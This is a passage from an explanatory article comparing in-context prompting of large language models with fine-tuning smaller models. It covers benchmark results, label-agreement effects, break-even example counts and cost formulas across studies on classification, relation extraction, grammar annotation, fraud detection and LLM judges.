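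The unlabelled text mattered little for accuracy. On three of the tasks, the group of trained copies scored 68.0 without it and the final model scored 66.6 with it, though a group is more awkward to run. The choice of examples mattered more. Two other random sets of 32 gave averages of 63.2 and 67.6 on those tasks, compared with 65.4 for GPT-3. GPT-3's score averages over fresh examples for most questions, so another draw could easily reverse ALBERT's lead of two or three points. The results therefore show only a rough tie between the two models, though GPT-3 is 785 times as large.

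ALBERT and GPT-3 also differ in design, so Schick and Schütze compared prompting and training on one model. They used XLNet, which can read longer texts than ALBERT, and gave it the same 32 examples either in a prompt or as training data. On CB, which tests whether a model can tell if a text's author believes a statement, XLNet scored 56.3% with the prompt and 88.7% after training. On RTE, it scored 49.5% with the prompt and 60.4% after training.

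They also trained a 345-million-parameter GPT-2, which can be compared with the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 on the development sets of the same three tasks.

| Task | GPT-3 350M, 32 examples in the prompt | GPT-2 345M, trained on 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| CB (% correct) | 58.9 | 73.2 |
| RTE (% correct) | 48.4 | 47.7 |
| MultiRC (% of questions fully correct) | 11.8 | 12.4 |

After training on 32 examples, GPT-2 did better on CB than a prompted GPT-3 of its size and about the same on the other tasks. CB's development set has fewer than 60 examples, so the 14-point lead comes from about eight of them. Both models scored below chance on RTE, so neither training nor prompting made them good at inference. ALBERT reached 74.7% on RTE under the same set-up as GPT-2. Schick and Schütze suspect that reading only from left to right held GPT-2 back, but it was also pretrained on different text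 from ALBERT.

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, repeated the comparison with a larger trained model. Like LoRA, their method leaves the original parameters frozen, but it learns multipliers that strengthen or weaken signals inside the network. With 20 to 70 examples per task, as many as Brown and colleagues had used, their 11-billion-parameter model scored a median of 72.4% across nine datasets, compared with 66.6% for GPT-3.

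But the 11-billion-parameter model started with an advantage over GPT-3. It was T0, a version of Google's T5 that other researchers had already trained on a large mixture of tasks written out as prompts. With no examples, T0 scored 66.9% on the nine datasets, matching GPT-3's score with dozens of examples. The few-example training added 5.5 points, and the rest of the model's accuracy came from the earlier training.

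Liu and colleagues also developed their recipe on these nine datasets, using a smaller version of T0. RAFT is a better check, with 11 practical classification tasks, 50 labelled examples for each, no development set and hidden test answers. They applied the recipe to it unchanged and scored 75.8%, against 62.7% for GPT-3 and 73.5% for the human baseline. Each training run took about half an hour on one GPU. They estimated that a run used as much computation as GPT-3 uses to answer 20 questions with 41 examples in each prompt.

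### The same model both ways

None of these comparisons used the same large model throughout, which also affected research on whether training on examples makes a model brittle. Several studies had found that prompted models handle questions unlike their examples better than fine-tuned models do. Mosbach and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned models in such studies were often hundreds of times smaller. They used OPT, a family of open models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text. They gave each model the same 16 examples, either in a prompt or as training data, and repeated this with ten sets of examples.

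The two methods did about equally well on new questions of the same kind. HANS was a harder test, made up of sentence pairs on which a common shortcut fails. For example, "The lawyer was seen by the judge" and "The lawyer saw the judge" share nearly all their words, so a model that relies on shared words will wrongly conclude that the second follows from the first. The table shows how many points higher the fine-tuned model scored on HANS than the prompted model of the same size.

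| Examples taken from | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 3 | 12 | 11 | −2 |
| MNLI | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Fine-tuning beat prompting at the middle model sizes and matched it at 30 billion parameters, the size at which prompting first began to work on HANS. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning outperforms prompting for their largest model, but that depends on how one chooses when to stop training. The figures above come from stopping at the best score on familiar questions. Fine-tuned models, including small ones, do better if training stops at the best score on HANS itself, but this requires labelled examples of the unfamiliar kind. In one test with the 13-billion-parameter model, 50 such examples were almost as good as the whole set for choosing when to stop.

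Neither method was dependable, as results varied widely from one set of 16 examples to the next. On a third task, spotting duplicate questions, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the most common answer. Fine-tuning can use any number of examples, an advantage that a comparison at 16 examples doesn't show. Thirty-two RTE examples are too long for OPT's context window of 2,048 tokens, but the larger fine-tuned models kept improving on both kinds of question as Mosbach and colleagues added more examples.

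### Learning facts from training text

Classification mostly requires a model to apply a skill. Prompting and fine-tuning may differ more when the examples carry new information. For *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), researchers built datasets whose answers could not come from pretraining. They gave large models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked questions that required the models to go beyond the wording they had read. Fine-tuned models can generalize surprisingly narrowly, and models given the information in the prompt did better in some cases.

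Suppose a document says that an invented firm called Tarnick belongs to another, Velmora. Fine-tuning on it raises the probability of "Velmora" after "Tarnick belongs to", but does not directly train the model to answer when someone asks what Velmora owns. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model can work out the answer from it. Researchers combined the two methods by having a model draw inferences from information in its prompt, then adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data, so that training also covers "Velmora owns Tarnick". This improved results on their own datasets and on other benchmarks.

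*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) continues work on this question using formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. It is already fairly clear, though, that training on the raw text of documents, as the climate project did, is an unreliable way to get answers about what they say, and that it is better to put the relevant passage in the prompt or to write out questions and answers and fine-tune on those.

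## When a small fine-tuned model beats a large general one

Prompting and fine-tuning perform about equally well when both use the same few dozen examples. But fine-tuning can also use thousands, and a small model trained on thousands of examples often beats a general model hundreds of times its size. Researchers saw this with GPT-3 and still see it with the models of 2026. In most of their comparisons, though, the small model also gets something that the large one lacks, and how much it wins by depends heavily on what that is.

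### Early tests on biomedical and other text

In 2022 Gutierrez and colleagues gave GPT-3 and several fine-tuned models of about BERT's size the same small sets of labelled biomedical text. The tasks were to find the names of things such as diseases and to classify how two of them are related. Even after the team corrected GPT-3's bias towards certain answers and chose demonstrations similar to each test sentence, it did clearly worse than the fine-tuned models and gained less from additional data. It had particular trouble when the right answer was "none", as in a sentence that names no disease.

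Edwards and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, widened the comparison to 16 datasets, from tweets to EU legislation. Small models fine-tuned on each dataset generally beat prompted ones such as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. But the fine-tuned models had between 517 and 143,614 training examples, while the prompted models were given at most one example per category, so the result mostly measures the benefit of the extra labels.

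### Relation extraction against GPT-5.4

In relation extraction, a model reads a sentence with two marked names and picks the relation between them from a fixed list. If the sentence says that Headley graduated from Northrop High School, the answer is "educatedAt". Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 200,000 examples pooled from seven datasets of news, web and Wikipedia text. They compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three models got the list of allowed labels and no demonstrations. Scores are F1, from 0 to 1, counting only pairs that have a relation or for which a model predicts one.

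| Dataset | Fine-tuned Llama, 3 billion parameters | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 0.630 | 0.531 | 0.445 |
| SemEval | 0.864 | 0.710 | 0.709 |
| CoNLL04 | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| NYT11 | 0.812 | 0.649 | 0.692 |
| GIDS | 0.820 | 0.791 | 0.799 |
| Re-DocRED | 0.727 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| REBEL | 0.906 | 0.684 | 0.547 |
| Average | 0.821 | 0.693 | 0.662 |

The small model won on every dataset, by margins far too wide to be chance. But it had trained on labelled examples from the same seven datasets, while the two large models had seen none. GPT-5.4 also ran at its default setting, without extended reasoning, and newer models have since overtaken both large models. Christou and Tsoumakas did not test the large models with several dozen solved examples or a definition of each label in the prompt, either of which would have been fairer.

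A 125-million-parameter RoBERTa, an older model that only classifies, averaged 0.826 after fine-tuning on each dataset separately. This shows that the advantage comes from the labels and not from anything special about small language models that write text.

### Learning a dataset's own label rules

CoNLL04 is the clearest example of what a model can learn from labels. It has five relations, and the prompt gives the type of each name, such as person or organisation. Each ordered pair of types always goes with the same relation, so a lookup table scores 1.000 without using the sentence. Fine-tuning lets a model learn this table from examples, while GPT-5.4 had to judge the relation from the sentence. Its six-point deficit is therefore weak evidence of how well it reads.

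One way to separate skill from agreement with the labelers is to imagine that a second careful team relabels the test. A model's advantage reflects skill if it would survive the relabeling, and agreement with the first team if it would not. Some errors in these datasets clearly reflect disagreement with the first team rather than a lack of skill. In one passage of fiction, a character compares portraits of "his father" and "his uncle", whom the text calls two brothers. The expected label for the pair is "sibling_of", and "relative_of" scores zero although it is also true.

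The gap was widest on PG-Fiction, a set of passages from novels. The best fine-tuned model scored 0.749, compared with 0.324 for GPT-5.4 and 0.334 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The labels came from another language model, GPT-4o, which was supposed to use 48 relations but added 90 of its own. When Christou and Tsoumakas counted only the 48, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.440 and the fine-tuned model's barely changed. On Biographical, which they describe as annotated by people, GPT-5.4 scored 0.832 and the fine-tuned model 0.917. The fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-5.4 was thus about 43 points on PG-Fiction, where it could learn GPT-4o's labeling patterns, and about 8 on Biographical, where it could not. The comparison is rough because the two sets also differ in difficulty and number of labels.

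Users often want a model that agrees with the annotators. A company that sorts complaints by its own categories, for example, needs a model that follows its rules, including the arbitrary ones. But this agreement is a poor reason to call the small model better at understanding text.

### Fixing the output format

A program that reads a model's answers may reject a correct one because of its format. Preply, an online tutoring company, wanted to mark which of 34 grammar concepts a learner used in a sentence, quote the exact words, and judge whether the use was correct. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with 0.8 billion parameters, to do this. Before fine-tuning, the program could not read the model's answers in 75% to 92% of cases. After fine-tuning, it could not read them in 0.03% of cases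 on the harder of two test sets.

The fine-tuned model also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which worked from a prompt. The table gives results on 689 utterances that follow the normal mix of lessons. Precision is the share of a model's annotations that are right, and recall is the share of the right annotations that it found.

| What has to match | GPT-5.6 Sol, precision / recall | Fine-tuned 0.8B, precision / recall |
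|---|---|---|
| Concept | 87.7 / 89.7 | 91.7 / 94.4 |
| Concept and exact words | 79.6 / 81.4 | 86.9 / 89.4 |
| Concept, exact words and verdict | 74.4 / 76.0 | 82.7 / 85.2 |

The fine-tuned model leads in recall by 4.7 points when it only has to name the concept and by 9.1 points when everything must match. More than a third of the 9.1-point gap appears only when the quoted words must be identical, which requires the model to guess how many words around an error the annotators would include. The 4.7-point lead may well reflect skill, since at least two people judged each utterance and a third settled their disagreements. But Preply tested its own product on private data, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

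The small model's training labels came largely from GPT-5.4, which it then outperformed. Celikik and colleagues first trained it on GPT-5.4's raw annotations, and its recall on the strictest measure was 44.5%, below GPT-5.4's own 62.9%. They then had GPT-5.4 review its annotations with hints from a grammar program, rejected quotations that did not match the source, and added synthetic sentences with rare concepts. Training on about 187,000 of these cleaned examples raised recall to 85.2%, mostly because the labels were better.

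Answering in the right format is separate from being good at the task, and there are easier ways to achieve it than fine-tuning. In the tests on fiction and biographies, GPT-5.4 gave an allowed label 87% of the time, and the best fine-tuned models did so over 99% of the time. But a program can prevent a model from writing anything except an allowed label. Fine-tuning can also break the format. Of the 30 models that Christou and Tsoumakas trained, one scored zero because it wrote out reasoning instead of a label, and another scored 0.277 because it used labels from the wrong datasets.

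### Matching how often each answer occurs

In TACRED, 78.6% of the marked pairs have no relation on the list. A model that doesn't know this will find too many relations. Suppose the wording of a sentence is three times as likely if the two names are related as if they are not. With both cases equally common, the probability of a relation is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. With TACRED's proportions, it is

(3 × 0.214) / (3 × 0.214 + 1 × 0.786) = 0.45

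and the best answer changes to "no relation". The sentence and the reading of it are the same in both cases. Fine-tuning supplies the proportions automatically, because most of the training examples have that answer. GPT-3's trouble with "none" in the biomedical tests probably had a similar cause.

*When Rubrics Change* (2026) reports the effect of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to score student essays for critical thinking. Without examples, the model gave most essays one of a few common levels. Fine-tuning raised F1 from 0.222 to 0.353, but accuracy only from 0.372 to 0.399. F1 improved much more because neglecting the rare levels had lowered it sharply. Both results come from the same model, so size cannot explain the difference.

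Knowing what proportion of essays gets each score helps only while those proportions stay the same, so it is knowledge of the dataset rather than of essays. If next year's class writes better essays, the learned proportions will pull its scores down towards last year's.

### Using more examples than a prompt holds

Prompts can now be much longer than GPT-3's 2,048 tokens, but some datasets are still too large to fit in one. Dou, Jain and colleagues at Visa (*VRLLM*, 2026) wanted to detect a very rare, unspecified kind of transaction. They turned each payment record into 600 to 1,300 tokens of text and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on billions of them. A million-token prompt would hold roughly a thousand records, and a random sample that small might not include a single positive case.

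The company measured recall, the share of positive cases caught, at a fixed rate of false alarms. The fine-tuned model caught 38.3%, while the large general models caught none. Newer general models did better on other measures but stayed at zero on this one. The company gave them no examples, tested them on only 10,000 transactions, and discloses neither the false-alarm rate nor how many of those transactions were positive. It is therefore hard to conclude more from the zero than that the models were useless for this purpose as prompted.

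In Dou and colleagues' study, four models built to learn from tables placed in their context each received 800,000 labelled transactions and caught between 3.2% and 6.1%. Visa's existing system, which is not a large language model fine-tuned in this way, caught 37.5%. A design suited to learning from billions of records mattered most, and the language model added less than a point.

*OraclePhys* (2026), a smaller experiment, directly compares training a model with putting worked examples in a prompt. It uses structural mechanics questions, such as which storey of a building is critical. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 4,000 structures, scored 0.30 higher than Claude Opus 4.8 with 32 worked examples in its prompt. Claude did about as well as a simple 30-line formula. The correct answers are calculated, so the trained model's advantage reflects skill rather than agreement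 with anyone's taste. However, a modern prompt can hold far more than 32 examples, and a specialised model that was not a language model did equally well on the harder structures.

### Learning a field's vocabulary

Particle physicists use a programming language called FORM to manipulate very long formulas. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 4,633 checked programs beat a 756-billion-parameter model by more than 20 percentage points, even though the larger model had 6,000 characters of documentation in its prompt. The researchers ran every program and compared its output with the correct result, so the gap reflects real skill at writing correct FORM code.

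They attribute the result to the large model never having seen FORM in pretraining. That is probably too strong, since the manual and some code are public, though FORM code is certainly scarce. Because of the cost, they did not test any GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so the result doesn't show how the strongest general models would do.

Further pretraining on a domain may help less when its vocabulary is already common on the web. Christou and Tsoumakas continued the pretraining of their Llama model on about 80 million tokens of fiction before fine-tuning it on labelled passages. This raised the average score on the two literary datasets by only 0.001. They suspect that the model had already been trained on many of the same classic novels, and they leave open whether the result would be different for medicine or law.

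### A perfect score on compass directions

*Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of 5,760 questions like this one: Someone walks south along the east shore of a lake. In which direction is the lake? The answer is west. If the walker is on the east shore of an island and the question is about the sea, the answer is east. A program generated the questions from six templates by changing the directions, the pronoun and the way of travelling.

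Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 1 billion parameters, answered 4.38% of the questions correctly, below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight directions. Most of its wrong answers repeated a direction from the question. It scored 11.4% with 16 solved examples in the prompt and 20.0% with 400 examples, which took about 14,000 tokens. After fine-tuning on about 78% of the questions, it answered every test question correctly.

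The test questions came from the same templates as the training questions, so some differed from a training question only in having "cycling" in place of "walking". Andreakis and colleagues tested the effect of this by withholding parts of the data. A model trained only on the basic lake template scored 0% on the island questions, because it always applied the rule for lakes. A model trained without north-east or south-west correctly answered a third of the questions with those directions.

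They then wrote their own training questions with different words and places, such as Jeff sauntering along the border of San Marino. This is a stronger test, but they built the training set in stages and checked the benchmark results after each. With 107,520 examples, the model made five errors, all on one template. They added paraphrases of that template, and the score reached 100%. By then they were using the benchmark as a development set, so the last few points don't measure performance on unseen questions. Three other small models also reached 100% with the same training data.

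The large models in this comparison were old and were given no examples. Andreakis and colleagues took the models' scores, 92% for OpenAI's o1 and 83% for GPT-4.5, from papers published in 2024 and 2025. They did not run any newer large model, and one from late 2026 might close the gap between o1's score and the small model's without any training on the task. They conclude that the small model matches sentence patterns and has no general grasp of space.

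### How many labelled examples it takes

The break-even point is the number of labelled examples at which a fine-tuned small model catches up with a prompted large one. If F_small(n) is the small model's average score after training on n examples and F_large is the large model's average score, then

break-even point = the smallest n for which F_small(n) ≥ F_large

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, estimated how many training examples a small fine-tuned model needs to match a large general one on each of eight datasets. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on 10 examples, then on increasing numbers up to the full dataset, and repeated each training run 100 times with different random choices. The general models included LLaMA-2 13B and GPT-3.5. The table shows how many training examples RoBERTa needed to match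 the better of those two, each prompted with two solved examples per category.

| Dataset | Categories | Examples needed on average | Allowing for variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS (voice commands) | 7 | 35 | 50 |
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 40 | 60 |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 50 | 50 |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 50 | 100 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 2 | 225 | 400 |
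| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 2 | 250 | 1,500 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 5,500 | 8,000 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 2 | 6,000 | not reached |

The paper's subtitle gives the figure as 100 labelled samples, which is fair as an order of magnitude, but no dataset in the table has an average close to 100. Four needed 50 examples or fewer, and the other four needed between 225 and 6,000. Pecher and colleagues stress the number of categories, with two-way choices needing more data. The kind of task explains the difference equally well. The four datasets that needed the fewest examples all sort texts by topic or purpose, which a few words usually reveal, while BoolQ requires reading a passage and drawing a conclusion.

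The last column matters because a user trains a model only once and may get a below-average run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompted model averages 80 points with a standard deviation of 2, and a small model trained on 100 examples averages 81 with a standard deviation of 5. One standard deviation below its average, the small model scores 76, while the prompted model scores 82 at one standard deviation above its own. With 300 examples, the small model averages 86 with a standard deviation of 3, so even the unlucky run scores 83. Allowing for the spread therefore moves the break-even point from 100 examples to 300. In the study, it typically doubled or tripled the number of examples needed. In the worst case, it raised the number BERT needed on BoolQ to match a group of mid-sized models from 500 to 8,000.

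The counts also cover only the training examples, although the researchers used separate validation data to decide when to stop training. They developed a single prompt format on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and ran GPT-3.5 only ten times. A better prompt would have raised the break-even points.

A better general model also raises the number of training examples a fine-tuned model needs to beat it, often by a lot. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the sentence-pair test MNLI, accuracy rose only slowly after the first 1,000 examples. Fewer than 1,000 examples are enough to beat a prompted model that scores 80%, but beating one that scores 89% takes more than 10,000, and no amount tested in that experiment is enough to beat one that scores 92%. The largest general models in the break-even study date from 2023, so its example counts are probably too low for a choice made in late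 2026.

Another alternative to prompting is to fine-tune a model that can already follow instructions. Pecher and colleagues did this with several models, which scored almost as well with 10 labelled examples as with the full dataset. One of them, Flan-T5, had an advantage on AG News because its developers had already trained it on that dataset, as Edwards and Camacho-Collados point out.

### Long prompts against one training run

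A small fine-tuned model can be cheaper than a large prompted one even when it is no more accurate. A prompted model has to process the instructions and examples again for every question, while a fine-tuned model has most of them in its parameters. Preply's prompt was 3,810 tokens long for GPT-5.4 and 375 for the fine-tuned model. Let N be the number of questions, L and l the lengths of the long and short prompts, and p and q the price per token of the large and small models. The small model also requires n labelled examples, which cost a each, and a training run, which costs T.

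cost of prompting = N × L × p

cost of fine-tuning = n × a + T + N × l × q

The two are equal when

N = (n × a + T) / (L × p − l × q)

This example uses Preply's prompt lengths and some invented prices: $2 per million tokens for the large model, $0.10 for the small one, 1,000 labels at 50 cents each, and $20 for training. One question costs about 0.76 cents on the large model with the long prompt and almost nothing on the small model with the short one. The fine-tuned model recovers its $520 upfront cost after about 69,000 questions. Many providers charge less for a prompt that starts with the same text each time. If that cut the price of the long prompt to a tenth, the fine-tuned model would need about 720,000 questions to recover its cost.

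In this example the labels cost 25 times as much as the training, which is common for small models. Christou and Tsoumakas trained each 3-billion-parameter model in at most 22 hours on one consumer graphics card. The formula leaves out the price of the output and the price of keeping a server running, which matters for a service with little traffic. It also assumes that the task stays the same, but a new category can require new labels and another training run. Preply estimates, from its own traffic and load tests, that serving the small model costs about a sixteenth as much as serving GPT-5.4.

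### General models that beat specialists

In 2023 Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether prompting alone could make GPT-4 beat models tuned for medicine. GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, compared with 86.5% for Google's medically tuned Med-PaLM 2. For each question, a program found the most similar questions in the training set and put them in the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 had written for them. The program then asked GPT-4 the question several times with the answer options in a different order and took the most common answer. With simpler prompts, GPT-4 had scored lower than Med-PaLM 2.

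This is strong evidence that adapting a model to a field such as medicine does not require changing its parameters. It is weaker evidence that labelled data is unnecessary, because the method chose its demonstrations from thousands of labelled questions. Med-PaLM 2 was also not a small model, so the comparison does not show whether a small fine-tuned model could have matched GPT-4.

BloombergGPT is often cited in the same debate. Bloomberg, the financial news company, trained it from scratch with 50 billion parameters on a mix that was about half financial text. In 2023, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan compared it with GPT-4. On a test of questions about figures in company reports, GPT-4 scored 76% without demonstrations, and BloombergGPT scored 43%. But BloombergGPT had not been trained on labelled examples of this task, so the result counts against domain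 training as a substitute for a stronger general model, not against fine-tuning on labels.

More recent evidence from physics also favors general models on questions that need broad knowledge. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about a method of nuclear fusion. Domain training and fine-tuning raised a 49-billion-parameter model's score by 10.7 points, or 36%, to about 40. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, at 69.2, without any special training for the test.

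A small fine-tuned model can match a large general one on a narrow task and still do worse overall. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026) tested models as the software behind a ticket and information kiosk. A fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters scored 91.3 on the core tasks, and two versions of GPT-5.6 scored 90.6 and 90.0. GPT-5.6 was better on the combined score and on questions designed to trip models up. A fine-tuned model with 9 billion parameters did no better on the core tasks than the one with 4 billion. Fine-tuning a model with 27 billion parameters, on shorter training sequences, made it significantly worse at them.

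### Outside the training domain

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, tested how fine-tuned models perform when the questions change after training. They trained models to grade other models' answers from 1 to 5 in English, Spanish and Basque, then measured the correlation between those grades and reference grades. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, and 0 means none.

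On a test built in the same way as its training data, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.836 in English, about level with GPT-5.2 at 0.844. In Basque it scored higher, 0.805 to 0.700. GPT-4o wrote the test answers, each to match a target grade, and that grade counted as correct. The small model had therefore learned to predict GPT-4o's target grades, so its score partly measures agreement with GPT-4o.

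In the second test, which used human grades, fine-tuning lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's correlation with those grades in English from 0.594 to 0.440. Another table in the paper gives the starting value as 0.524, which would make the drop smaller but still clear. GPT-5.2, with no training for the task, had the highest correlation, 0.684. With each pass through the training data, the fine-tuned model gave more answers the top grade. Its correlation with human grades fell for logical correctness and factual accuracy but rose slightly for conciseness and readability.

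Fine-tuning did improve the 8-billion-parameter version's result on the human grades, from 0.301 to 0.393. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that a small model starts with too little grading ability to lose much, while a large one already grades fairly well and learns patterns that make it worse. The fine-tuned small model was still far behind the large model without fine-tuning. For someone with no labelled examples from the right domain, the results favour prompting the largest model available over fine-tuning on examples from a neighbouring domain.

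Narrow training can also reduce a model's general ability. Andreakis and colleagues gave the 11 models from their withholding experiments an easy school science test. The original Gemma scored 68.9%, and the models trained on compass directions scored between 50.1% and 61.2%. On a different test of spatial reasoning, with longer chains of relations between points, they scored 13% to 15%, which was no better than before training. Guessing would score 11%.
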